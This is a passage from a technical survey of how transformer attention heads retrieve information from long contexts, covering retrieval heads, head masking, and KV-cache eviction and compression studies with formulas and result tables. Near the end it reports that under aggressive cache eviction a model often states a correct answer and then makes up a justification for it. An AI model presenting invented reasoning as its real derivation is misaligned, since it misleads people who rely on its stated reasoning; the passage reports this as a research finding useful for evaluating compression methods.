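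More recently, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues used probes in models with compressed caches. The probes could still work after the models had begun to invent answers, which they take as evidence that information can survive without being used. But these probes predicted only the category of the answer, such as a person or a location, and a vector can indicate that the answer is a person without containing the person's name. If the vectors came from prompts that included the question, the word "who" might have been enough to predict the category.

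The reverse also happened under moderate compression, when some probes became much less accurate but the models still answered correctly. Information that a simple probe can't decode may still be available to the model in a more complicated form, or at a position the probe didn't examine. Probes are useful for deciding where to look, but showing that a model can or can't use a token requires a test that changes the token's content.

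### Weak signals over many paths

A token might also become unusable gradually, as its signal weakens on the way to the answer. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) approaches this through graph neural networks, in which nodes repeatedly combine information from their neighbours. Repeated mixing can make all the nodes alike (over-smoothing). Some information can be lost or distorted when too much has to fit into a vector of fixed size (over-squashing). The network can also have too few layers for information to get from one node to another (under-reaching).

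Lee states that under-reaching never occurs in transformers, because a single read connects any two tokens that are allowed to interact. No stored token is therefore out of range, although a model may still have too few layers for a chain of several inferences. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues cite Lee when they write that a stored token can become unreachable, but Lee's article supports a weaker claim, that a token's signal can fade among many others.

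Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, introduced this analysis for models that predict the next token. They measured sensitivity, or how much the final vector changes when an input token's vector changes slightly. Lee and Clark give a general version for a source token $s$ and a destination $d$ that is $r$ layers further up:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_d^{(L+r)}}{\partial h_s^{(L)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^r \Big( \prod_{k=0}^{r-1} \big(I + A^{(L+k)}\big) \Big)_{ds}.$$

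Here $L$ is the starting layer, $A$ contains a layer's attention weights, $I$ represents the residual stream, and $C$ is a constant. Expanding the product gives one term for each route in the corrected graph, and each term is the product of the attention weights along that route. The formula is an upper limit on the token's influence, so a small value means the token has little influence, but a large value doesn't mean it has a lot.

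Barbero and colleagues connected the theory to failures of Gemini 1.5, then a leading model. When they asked it for the last digit of a long row of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first, which fits the theory, since an early token has more routes to the end. But adding a hint that the digit wasn't necessarily a one also helped considerably. The model apparently could use the zero but didn't always do so, because the hint shouldn't have helped much if the zero's signal had been too weak to recover under any instructions.

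The theory also leaves out much of what an induction head does, because Barbero and colleagues simplified the mathematics by treating the attention weights as independent of the input. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) points out that this ignores the effect of queries and keys. In START A B C A, the first A affects the answer only through B's key, so if the weights were fixed, replacing that A would not change the answer.

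Small changes to a token can be misleading even when the weights are free to respond, because the model may barely react to one even if its answer depends completely on that token. If a slight change to the first A lowers B's score from 6 to 5.9, B's weight falls only from 0.990 to 0.989. Replacing that A with another word lowers the score to 0 and the weight to 0.2.

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, tested the idea of many weak routes against actual replacements. They used a graph much like the corrected one, in which each link has a strength

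$$c_\ell(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar A^{\ell}_{ij} + \delta_{ij}\big),$$

where $\bar A^{\ell}_{ij}$ is the average attention weight across the layer's heads and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the two positions are the same and 0 otherwise. They treated the graph as an electrical network in which a link has resistance $1/c$. RIFT scores a token by the single route with the lowest total resistance. A link with a strength of 0.01 adds 100 to the total, so one weak step is enough to spoil a route.

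The researchers compared this score, which uses only the best single route, with methods that add up all routes, on 576 prompts and four models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the answer changed. The single-route score had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with these effects. Effective resistance, which combines all routes, had a correlation between −0.14 and 0.14 and mostly reflected how early a token came in the text. In a model with 28 layers, the previous token has 28 possible routes to the answer position, while a token 100 places back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. Adding up so many routes evidently obscures the few that carry useful information.

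This is good evidence that influence in these models depends on a few strong routes. It is less clear that the score can distinguish between relevant tokens. In the synthetic prompts, which made up most of the test, simply marking the tokens in the relevant records gave a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70 with the measured effects. Among the other tokens, the score's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. The score also doesn't measure what a head does with the content it reads. In START A B C A, C would score about as high as B, because the previous-token head reads C at the last position. No prompt had more than 307 tokens, so the results may not hold for long texts.

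In at least 94% of the prompts in each test set, the best route from the token that held the answer to the answer position was a single read. On the synthetic tasks, the Qwen3 models made this read at one particular layer in 87% of the prompts. This was layer 20 of 28 in both of the smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. Jin and colleagues suggest that the models retrieve the answer there, but they haven't tested this by intervening on those layers.

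## Heads that retrieve passages from long contexts

If a token can be stored but unusable, researchers should be able to make a model fail at questions about a text by switching off the heads that read it, even while the text stays in the cache. They have done this most often for a simple ability, finding a fact in a long text and repeating it. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced this ability to a small group of heads, which they named retrieval heads.

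### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Suppose a novel contains the stray sentence "Mira keeps her passport in the blue tin", and the question is where Mira's passport is. While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a needle token if its highest attention weight falls on that token and the model writes the same token at that step. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

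$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1.

Only 3–6% of heads reached this threshold, and roughly half to three quarters never copied anything. The share that reached it was similar in models from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen1.5 and Mistral families, with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Further training for chat or for longer texts hardly changed which heads reached it. The correlation between a base model's scores and those of its descendants was above 0.8, compared with below 0.1 for unrelated models.

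### How they differ from induction heads

Induction heads and retrieval heads both copy tokens from the context. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, while a retrieval head has to find the passage that answers the question, even if the passage and the question share few words. For example, if "blue" appears in the context only after "the", a simple induction head can't supply "blue" as the first word of the answer unless the question ends in "the".

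The retrieval score doesn't cleanly separate retrieval heads from induction heads, though. Once the model has written "blue", an ordinary induction head can attend to "tin" in the needle, which raises its retrieval score. Some overlap is therefore likely, but its size is unclear. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) argues that the two groups need not contain the same heads, but it doesn't measure how many heads belong to both.

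*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes induction heads that copy single tokens from an intermediate kind, concept induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning and also help with translation. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word. The text was still usable for a question about its meaning but no longer for an exact quotation.

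### Switching the heads off

Masking a head usually means setting its output to zero, which leaves the text in the cache. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on new needle tests fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less harm. Models often repeated only part of the needle when some of the retrieval heads were masked, and made up an answer when more were.

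Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on more realistic tasks. On questions about recent news articles, it lowered Mistral 7B's F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, by up to 23.1%. Masking random heads made no significant difference. Masking retrieval heads also made the model worse at knowledge questions and math word problems when it wrote out its reasoning, apparently because it missed details in the question.

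Removing any 50 heads might damage a model in general, so researchers use controls that remove random heads instead. The results of these controls depend on the task. Bayram hid a random five-character passphrase in passages from old books and masked 87 retrieval heads in OLMo 2 7B. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) applied the same kind of test, with long documents and slide decks, to a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text.

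| Test | Intact model | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passphrase in a long text | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Questions about long documents | 48.2% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Questions about slides | 71.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% |

General damage from masking heads explains none of the loss in the passphrase test, but it could explain over a third of the loss in the document test. There, masking random heads lowered the score by 16 points, and masking retrieval heads lowered it by 42.5. Retrieval heads still matter far more than the average head, but a study of a demanding task would exaggerate their role if it didn't also mask random heads as a control.

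Masking retrieval heads on a task that doesn't need the text can test whether they are simply important for everything, a possibility that masking random heads can't rule out. When Mistral 7B had to answer at once, without written reasoning, masking its retrieval heads made little difference. Wu and colleagues think it was relying on knowledge in its weights. The made-up answers to needle questions were also fluent, so the model could still use language well with its retrieval heads masked.

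The models in Bayram's study use rotary encoding, which marks position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key, with some pairs rotating faster than others as the position increases. Bayram also set the 32 slowest of the 128 dimensions to zero in the retrieval heads, which lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions in the same heads left accuracy at 98%, and zeroing the slowest 32 in other heads from the same layers had no effect. Rotary encoding doesn't change the values, so the retrieval heads could still copy the content, but they had presumably lost the ability to find it.

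These experiments establish that a model can hold a text in its cache and be unable to use it, but they do so by damaging the model, and the claim about routes concerns intact models. Wu and colleagues also offer some evidence on intact models. When an unmasked model quoted the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were reading from the wrong place. When it made up an answer, they attended mostly to the first token of the text, where heads tend to attend when nothing matches. This looks like a route failing while its tokens are still stored, but the order of events is uncertain. Once a model has begun an invented sentence, the needle no longer contains the words it is about to write, so the heads may have been idle because the answer was already wrong.

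### Using masked models to improve intact ones

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, turned the intervention into a way of reducing hallucination. Their method runs the normal model and a copy with masked retrieval heads side by side, and favours words that the normal model finds much likelier than the masked one does:

$$p(x) \propto \exp\big[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{normal}}(x) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(x)\big].$$

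Suppose the normal model gives "tin" and "drawer" a probability of 0.4 each, while the masked model gives them 0.1 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined method makes "tin" five times as likely as "drawer". The main version of DeCoRe raises $\alpha$ when the normal model is less certain.

If retrieval heads carry information from the text, DeCoRe should help most when the answer is in the text, and it roughly did. One test replaces the true answer in a document with a false one and checks whether the model follows the document. With a fixed $\alpha$, DeCoRe raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on this test from 60.6% to 64.4%. On two sets of trivia questions without documents, the gain was at most 0.4 points.

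An older method, context-aware decoding, makes the same kind of comparison with a copy of the model that never sees the document. It scored 74.2% on the test with false answers. The masked model may therefore still get a lot of information from the document through other heads, although the two methods might also differ in how strongly they weight the comparison.

Such a gain is indirect evidence, since comparing a model with any weakened copy of itself might help. Ma and Okazaki (2026) tested this possibility in *From Interpretability to Performance*. They trained models to prefer their normal answers to those they gave with retrieval heads masked, and compared this with masking other heads. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on tasks with 128,000 tokens of text rose from 46.4 to 48.7. Masking the same number of non-retrieval heads raised it to 47.2, so about a third of the gain did not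 depend on masking retrieval heads. The largest relative improvements were in citing sources and ranking passages.

Qwen3 8B gained less, and at 128,000 tokens it did slightly better after training with randomly masked heads. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to how widely each model spreads retrieval across its heads. Llama 3.1 concentrates it in a few heads, whereas in Qwen3 and OLMo 3 the remaining heads can make up for the masked ones, much as in the self-repair described earlier. Even recent models of similar size differ in how much they depend on a few retrieval heads.

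### The important heads depend on how one looks

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that looking for exact copying misses heads that find a passage by its relevance. They score a head by the attention it pays from the tokens of the question to the passages that contain the answer:

$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in D^*} a^{(h)}_{ij},$$

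where $q$ is the question, $D^*$ the relevant passages and $a^{(h)}_{ij}$ the head's attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. Seventy questions about long chat histories were enough to find such heads.

In Llama 3.1 8B, only eight of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 by the original score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 original heads reduced its performance far less, even though the researchers had chosen the original heads on that same test. A possible explanation is that query-focused heads work earlier, locating the passage as the model reads the question, and that many later heads can then copy it. Zhang and colleagues say that they don't fully understand the mechanism. Their selection method has nevertheless caught on, and *DySCO* (2026), which rescales attention while a model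 writes, uses it in place of the original.

Zhang and colleagues also used the heads to search a text. They had Llama 3.1 8B read around 100,000 tokens, then gave it only the passages that had received the most attention from 16 of these heads in a second run. On two benchmarks that require combining several facts, its answers improved by more than 10% compared with reading the whole text. So an intact model sometimes attends to the right passages without using them well. This is better evidence for the claim than masking, which damages the model. But it doesn't show that a route had failed, because the second run also removed a lot of distracting text.

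Other ways of choosing heads also give different lists. For Qwen2.5 7B, Bayram selected heads by their attention just before the answer, and separately by their attention while the model was writing it. Only 22% of the heads selected by either method were selected by both. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes retrieval-transition heads, which are involved in moving between languages. In English, German and Swahili, only two of the top 15 were also top retrieval heads.

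A head can also attend to a passage without passing on its content. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranked the heads of vision-language models by how much they attend to the relevant image and, separately, by how much recoverable information they write to the residual stream. The top 100 heads in the two rankings had only 35 to 47 in common. The study therefore set a head's output to zero instead of masking its query. A head with a masked query reads from the wrong places but still writes something, so masking doesn't show its full contribution.

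Retrieval also depends on the width of each head. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compared models of equal size with many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. Head width hardly affected general language modelling, but models with wide heads had a higher proportion of retrieval heads and found information in long texts more reliably. The advantage remained when the researchers froze the attention weights during training on long texts, so the embeddings and MLPs must also have adapted to support retrieval.

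A few results concern reasoning that the model writes out. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied Qwen and Gemma models that counted items in a long list by naming them one at a time. The researchers identified the heads that attended to the next item's record just before the model named it. Switching these heads off on new lists showed that they contribute causally to naming the next item. At least in this simple task, each written step depends on reading the original text again.

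### Giving the full cache only to some heads

If only some heads read distant text, the others don't need to store it. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to save memory. Its retrieval heads keep the keys and values of every token. All other heads, called streaming heads, keep only those of the first few and the most recent tokens.

Xiao and colleagues define retrieval heads by effect. A head belongs to the group if limiting it to recent and initial tokens substantially changes the model's output. To find these heads, they gave each one an adjustable gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

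$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{streaming attention},$$

and had the model recall ten 32-word passkeys hidden in a long text. Training kept the model's internal vectors close to the original ones while pushing the gates towards zero. Heads whose gates stayed high needed the whole text.

The system preserved accuracy on the needle test and most other long-text tasks when 25% of the heads in Llama 2 7B and 50% in Llama 3 8B had a full cache. These shares are far larger than the 5% of heads that copy needles. Shared keys and values explain part of the difference for Llama 3, since a group of four heads needs the full cache if any one of them does. If 5% of the heads were retrieval heads scattered at random, about 19% of the groups would contain one. But Llama 2 7B doesn't share keys and values, and far more than 5% of its heads also had a full cache.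 Many heads that never copy a needle therefore seem to need distant text for some other purpose, though Xiao and colleagues may have kept the full cache for more heads than necessary.

The right division also depends on the task. In *Cache Me If You Can*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained the gates to predict ordinary long texts instead of passkeys. Their system, PruLong, beat DuoAttention on most tasks. On recall tasks, it needed 12% less cache memory than earlier methods to keep at least 90% of the model's performance. A method that selects tokens by attention worked better than either system for learning from many examples and answering from retrieved documents.

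Reasoning models, which write long solutions before they answer, are harder to compress this way. Du, Jiang and colleagues (*Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, 2025) found that DuoAttention worked for an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B but much less well for a reasoning version. They therefore set the gates by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems. In two of three models, accuracy fell much more when they limited the heads selected by this method than when they limited DuoAttention's retrieval heads or random ones. In the third, Qwen3 4B, limiting either method's selected heads reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

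The errors also differed. Models kept writing fluently when their retrieval heads were limited, but often ran out of space before reaching an answer. When their reasoning heads were limited, they repeated themselves or gave wrong answers. This suggests that following a long solution requires partly different heads from looking up a fact. The comparison somewhat favours the reasoning heads, because Du and colleagues selected them on mathematics and tested them largely on mathematics.

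Results on longer texts suggest that reasoning needs more than a fifth of the heads, at least in the Llama model. On reasoning questions with 64,000 tokens of text, the model scored 49.3% with a full cache. With 60% of the heads limited, it scored 45.3% when the reasoning heads kept their full cache and 35.3% when DuoAttention's did. With 80% limited, the scores fell to 15% and 1.5%, even though the other heads still stored every token.

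### Letting a few layers choose for the rest

A model can also divide the work by layer. In *HySparse*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter model in which only five of the 49 layers read the whole text. Each of these full-attention layers records the highest attention weight in every block of 64 tokens. The sparse layers that follow reuse the full layer's keys and values, but only for the 16 blocks with the highest weights, 1,024 tokens in all. They also have a separate branch, with its own small cache, that reads the latest 128 tokens.

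With texts of 32,000 tokens, this model averaged 87.4 on RULER, a set of long-text tests, compared with 82.1 for an ordinary version with full attention in every layer. A version with the same five full-attention layers, but whose other layers could read only the latest 128 tokens, scored 69.5. The other layers therefore also needed access to distant tokens, though a small set selected for them was enough. Gao and colleagues trained the models with these limits from the start, so the results show how a model can learn to retrieve distant information, and an ordinary model may divide this work among its layers differently.

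The design could in principle break a chain of inferences. In "passport tin, tin kitchen, passport", a full layer might select the block that contains "passport tin" because it matches the final "passport". If "tin kitchen" is thousands of tokens away, a sparse layer that has just retrieved "tin" can't look it up until the next full layer. RULER includes a comparable task, in which the model follows a chain of variable assignments. HySparse scored lower than full attention on it with 16,000 tokens (90.3 against 95.4) but higher with 32,000 (89.6 against 74.5). The model can evidently still follow chains of this kind despite the restriction.

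The models work better with a separate branch for recent tokens that has its own keys and values. In 7-billion-parameter versions, removing this branch lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems from 37.7% to 29.7%, even though the full layers could still select recent blocks. Making the branch reuse the full layer's keys and values hurt performance similarly. Gao and colleagues suggest that keys and values suited to finding distant passages lack some of the detail needed to read nearby text.

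The large model did worst at listing the most common words in a text, where it scored 40.2 with 16,000 tokens, compared with 74.5 for full attention. This task depends on words scattered throughout the text, and a selection of 1,024 tokens would probably miss many of them. The smaller HySparse model has the same limit, but one in every four of its layers uses full attention, and it scored 60.8, compared with 37.1 for its full-attention counterpart. The number of full layers may therefore matter more for this task than the number of tokens each sparse layer can read.

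## What deleting tokens from the cache shows

Unlike masking, eviction leaves the model intact and removes some of the tokens its heads could read. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues base their claim about routes on eviction experiments. They argue that if reasoning depends on a small set of routes, a model should keep working as tokens are deleted, then fail suddenly when those routes are lost.

### Five models and seven tasks

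The researchers tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the cache, choosing entries by a score that estimates how much attention each one will get from later tokens. One eviction method, FINCH, splits the text into segments and deletes the lowest-scoring tokens in each. The other, AdaKV, ranks the entries of all heads together, so some heads can keep many more than others.

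The passages use invented names, so the models can't answer from what they learned in training. The table gives F1 scores with nothing deleted and the question shown after the passage.

| Task | Words per passage | What the questions require | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | about 175 | Facts about one subject | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| Knowledge manipulation | 32 | Details from a template biography | 91.3 | 92.2 |
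| Multi presence | about 500 | Facts about a subject that recurs often | 79.6 | 73.6 |
| Multi entity | about 500 | Facts about several linked subjects | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Long context | about 1,100 | Facts that lie far apart | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| Coreference | 44 | Answering "I don't know" if the question uses the wrong pronoun | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| Hops | about 1,100 | Following a chain of linked entities | 31.5 | 27.1 |

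The two tasks with passages of under 50 words account for 124,000 of the nearly 130,000 questions. Hops comes closest to the reasoning that the claim about routes concerns, but both models do badly on it even with a full cache. Some of the correct answers are long phrases, so differences in wording may explain part of the low score. Still, we can't learn much about what deletion destroys from a task that the models mostly fail before any tokens are deleted.

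Moderate deletion often did little harm. On the template biographies, both models stayed above 90 until about 40% of the cache entries were gone. But near 90% deletion, all five models invented answers much more often. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues call this a safety cliff and compare it to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

### Erasure and the cliff

They attribute the cliff mainly to erasure, in which no head still holds the answer. Their measure of it is the Global Eviction Ratio. If $T_{\text{ans}}$ is the set of answer tokens and $\alpha$ the share of the cache deleted, then

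$$\text{GER}(\alpha) = \frac{\big|\{\,t \in T_{\text{ans}} : \text{no head keeps } t\,\}\big|}{|T_{\text{ans}}|}.$$

If the answer is "blue tin", and every head has deleted "tin" but at least one keeps "blue", the ratio is 0.5.

The ratio rose steeply near 90% deletion and correlated strongly with invented answers. Erasure probably does some harm, but this correlation is weak evidence of how many of the failures it explains. Both quantities rise with the amount deleted, so they would correlate even if something else caused the failures. A better test would compare questions at the same level of deletion and check whether the models fail more often when the answer tokens are gone.

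The evidence for a phase transition is weaker still. The steepest rise comes at 90%, the highest level tested, so we can't tell whether the curve levels off beyond it. The percentage scale also makes the last step look more sudden than it is, because going from 10% to 20% deletion removes a ninth of the remaining entries, while going from 80% to 90% removes half. On the multi-entity task, the 3B and 14B Qwen models lost accuracy in roughly a straight line, without a sudden drop.

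### What redundancy predicts

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also offer a bound to explain why moderate deletion does so little harm. Suppose $k$ routes through separate heads lead to an answer token, and each head keeps that token with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one route survives is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each route has a 10% chance of surviving, the probability that at least one survives is 0.57 with 8 independent routes and 0.97 with 32. If all heads delete the same tokens, the probability stays at 0.10 however many routes there are. The next table shows the probability of the opposite outcome, that every head deletes the token.

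| Share deleted | 2 independent heads | 8 independent heads | 32 independent heads | Any number of heads that delete the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 5.8% | under 0.1% | 70% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 90% | 81% | 43% | 3.4% | 90% |

With eight heads, complete loss is rare at first and then quickly becomes common. Multiplying probabilities can therefore produce something like a cliff, even without a sudden change in how attention is organised.

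The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. Qwen2.5 3B has two key-value heads per layer and the 14B model has eight. If deletions were independent across the heads in a layer, deleting half of each head's tokens would remove a quarter of the tokens from both heads in the 3B model, but almost none from all eight in the 14B model. Yet models of different sizes broke down at similar levels of deletion, between 70% and 90%. This comparison isn't decisive, because a token deleted from every head in one layer may survive in another layer.

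Roy, Zhai and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Coverage-Driven KV Cache Eviction for Efficient and Improved Inference of LLM*. They studied SnapKV, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt. SnapKV scored tokens similarly across heads and layers, so most heads and layers kept the same tokens, largely from the last part of the text. The researchers then changed the scoring to favour tokens that earlier layers had dropped, and had some heads judge importance over a longer stretch of text. With Llama 3.1 8B and the same cache size, these changes improved on existing methods by an average of 1.61 points over 16 tests, and by up to 10.35 points on a single test.

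The average gain is small, so overlap between heads probably explains only part of the harm. At a fixed cache size, keeping more distinct tokens means keeping each in fewer heads. Since this helped, a token can often be used even if only a few heads still hold it.

The bound also ignores every token except the answer. To follow "passport tin, tin kitchen", the model must read from both pairs. If each entry it needs survives with probability 0.1, a route that needs two entries survives with probability 0.01. With 32 independent routes, at least one survives only 28% of the time. This fits the finding that scores fell faster on multi-hop questions than on direct ones. But because the loss of tokens alone could explain the faster decline, it doesn't show that a route can fail while its tokens remain.

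### Tokens that survive but go unread

Of the two failures that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues propose, only rigidity concerns tokens that remain in the cache. In rigidity, the answer is still in at least one head's cache, but the heads concentrate on the same few tokens and don't attend to it. The researchers measure this concentration by finding the token that each head in a layer attends to most, then dividing the number of different tokens by the number of heads. If six of eight heads attend most to one token, and the other two each attend most to a token of their own, the value is 3/8. They call the measure consensus, although a lower value means more agreement.

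Heads in the Llama models agreed more in early layers than in later ones, while heads in the Qwen models started out diverse and converged near the final layer. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues suggest that late agreement leaves a model unable to redirect its attention when deletion removes the tokens its heads converged on.

This is the researchers' interpretation of attention patterns, and they didn't test it by changing those patterns. To do so, they would need to make the heads agree more or less while keeping the cache the same, and see whether the answers changed. The measure is also ambiguous, because idle heads that attend to the first token of a text count as agreeing.

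The proposition behind rigidity assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It concerns a token that a share $\rho$ of the heads attend to most. If this token is deleted, those heads must attend to other tokens, and if these don't include the answer, the model becomes less likely to read the answer. But deletion can also help, because softmax redistributes the deleted token's weight among the remaining tokens. If a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the deleted token and 0.05 to the answer, the answer's weight rises to 0.50.

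The researchers then divide failures into two groups. If $F$ is a failure and $E$ is erasure of the answer,

$$\Pr(F) = \Pr(F \mid E)\Pr(E) + \Pr(F \mid \text{not } E)\Pr(\text{not } E).$$

The study links the last term to rigidity, but the term also includes every mistake the model would have made with a full cache. Qwen2.5 7B scores 27 on Hops when nothing has been erased, so compression isn't needed to explain most of its failures there. The term also includes cases where the answer was simply deleted from the one head that would have read it. The study's probes can't settle whether rigidity causes the failures, because they decoded only the answer's category.

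### Effects that precede any deletion

In some experiments, the prompt listed possible questions before the passage, so the eviction method could take them into account. On coreference, this lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 75.6 to 60.9 and Qwen2.5 7B's from 78.9 to 52.0. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues attribute the drops to question-aware pruning, which they think makes models commit to an answer too early.

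But these scores come from a table labelled 0% compression. If nothing was pruned, pruning can't explain the difference. The more likely cause is that only one of the prompts listed the questions before the passage.

A second effect has the same problem. The researchers report that compression lowers scores more on questions about a named subject than on questions that describe a subject and ask for its name. For Llama 3 8B on the multi-presence task, the scores are 68.0 and 91.3 respectively. Their average is 79.6, the same as the score with nothing deleted, so the 23-point gap seems to have existed before compression.

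The study therefore gives good evidence that models can lose a lot of their cache before their answers get worse, and that losing every copy of an answer is harmful. It doesn't establish that intact models fail to read answers that are still in the cache.

### Deletion while the model is still reasoning

In that study, the model read the whole passage before any tokens were deleted. Reasoning models are a harder test because a long solution can fill the cache while the model is still writing it. If entries are deleted at that point, later tokens can't copy anything from them.

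Song, Jo and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Path Compression* that deleting most of a model's cached reasoning did little harm. Each time the model writes another 4,096 tokens, their method scores the earlier reasoning tokens by how much attention they get from the latest 32 tokens and keeps the highest-scoring quarter. It scores the kept tokens again in each later round. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 52.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 79.5% to 78.3% for QwQ-32B.

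Two older methods did much worse on the smaller model at the same fourfold compression. H2O, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention over time, reached 45.0%. TOVA, which drops the token that gets the least attention at the current step, reached 31.7%.

The advantage over these methods is clear, but the small loss relative to a full cache is less certain. The model tried each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems eight times, so the 2.6-point loss is about six of 240 attempts. Song and colleagues also used this test to choose the 32-token window. Windows of 1, 8 and 128 tokens gave 48–49%.

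The researchers attribute the tolerance for deleted tokens to repetition. In one solution, QwQ-32B found the right answer early and then derived it again several times. If later text restates a result, the cache can still contain that result after the original statement is deleted.

Deleting more often lowered accuracy, apparently because some tokens disappeared before the model needed them. *G-KV* (2025) also reports that the tokens receiving the most attention change as the model writes. *AvoKV-E* (2026) removed 892 entries, one at a time, from five mathematical solutions and compared the model's next eight predictions with and without each entry. Attention alone poorly predicted which entries mattered, and some that received little attention at first were read much later. A token that no head is reading at a given moment may therefore still be reachable.

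The amount of attention lost is also a poor predictor of how much deleting tokens harms the model's answers. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep*, a September 2026 study of long prompts, used SnapKV to keep 128 tokens per head. The deleted tokens would have received 16.7% of the attention on average, and over 43% in a tenth of cases. But methods that compensated for the missing content didn't improve the answers.

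Deleting tokens from the cache can also make a model write more. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) reports that an eviction method made solutions to a set of 500 mathematics problems 39% longer for one model and 79% longer for another. Longer solutions partly cancel the saving in memory traffic. They also make results harder to interpret, because a model may recover a lost step by rewriting it, or may digress and run out of space.

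In the worst cases, models repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. *EpiKV* (2026) found that filling the cache with the next-best tokens by a fixed score made these loops worse, whereas keeping the tokens that the model's recent queries attended to let it finish. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) traced the loops to the loss of a few unusually large value vectors. Both findings suggest that missing entries cause the loops, because the loops stopped when the right entries were kept.

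The second of these studies also compares eviction with selective reading, which keeps the whole cache but reads only part of it at each step, so a skipped token can still be read later. Selective methods have usually been more accurate, so permanent deletion seems to reduce accuracy. But a version of eviction that protected the large values and made some choices at random beat the best selective method on average over six reasoning tasks, with Qwen3 models and fourfold compression.

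*Spend Bytes on Breadth* (2026) cites a finding that random deletion works about as well as deletion by importance at fourfold compression, provided the prompt stays intact. Randomness may help because it makes heads less likely to delete the same tokens. If eight heads each keep a random quarter of the tokens, about 90% of tokens survive in at least one head. Random deletion would probably do much worse if reasoning depended on a few irreplaceable entries in particular heads.

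### Keeping every token in less memory

Researchers can keep every token in compressed form to test whether a model fails because tokens were lost or because it didn't read them. If the model then works normally, the missing tokens caused the failure, not the smaller memory.

In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) tested cache compression on finished solutions. Qwen3 8B first solved each problem with a full cache. The researchers then gave it the same reasoning again, compressed its cache entries, and had the model write out its answer, so every method started from identical text. The eviction methods kept 256 tokens, while KIVI kept all of them but stored most numbers with only 2 bits.

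| Cache | AIME accuracy | Correct AIME answers with faulty reasoning | Accuracy on long-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.4% | 4.3% | 78.9% |
| Every token at 2 bits (KIVI) | 67.4% | 4.5% | 64.3% |
| 256 tokens (SnapKV) | 50.0% | 65.5% | 59.5% |
| 256 tokens (HeadKV) | 48.1% | 58.5% | 61.2% |

SnapKV had the highest AIME accuracy of the ten eviction methods, but about two thirds of its correct answers came with faulty reasoning. A language model judged the reasoning, and a human checker agreed with its judgments in about 95% of a sample. In most of the faulty cases, the model stated the right answer and then made up a justification for it. Evidently the cache still held the answer, or a strong hint of it, after the steps that led to it were lost.

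Ai and colleagues also analyzed just the problems where the full and compressed caches led to the same correct answer and the reasoning with the full cache was sound. SnapKV made the reasoning faulty in 64.8% of these cases and KIVI in 4.2%. This is good evidence that accuracy can hide the loss of supporting steps.

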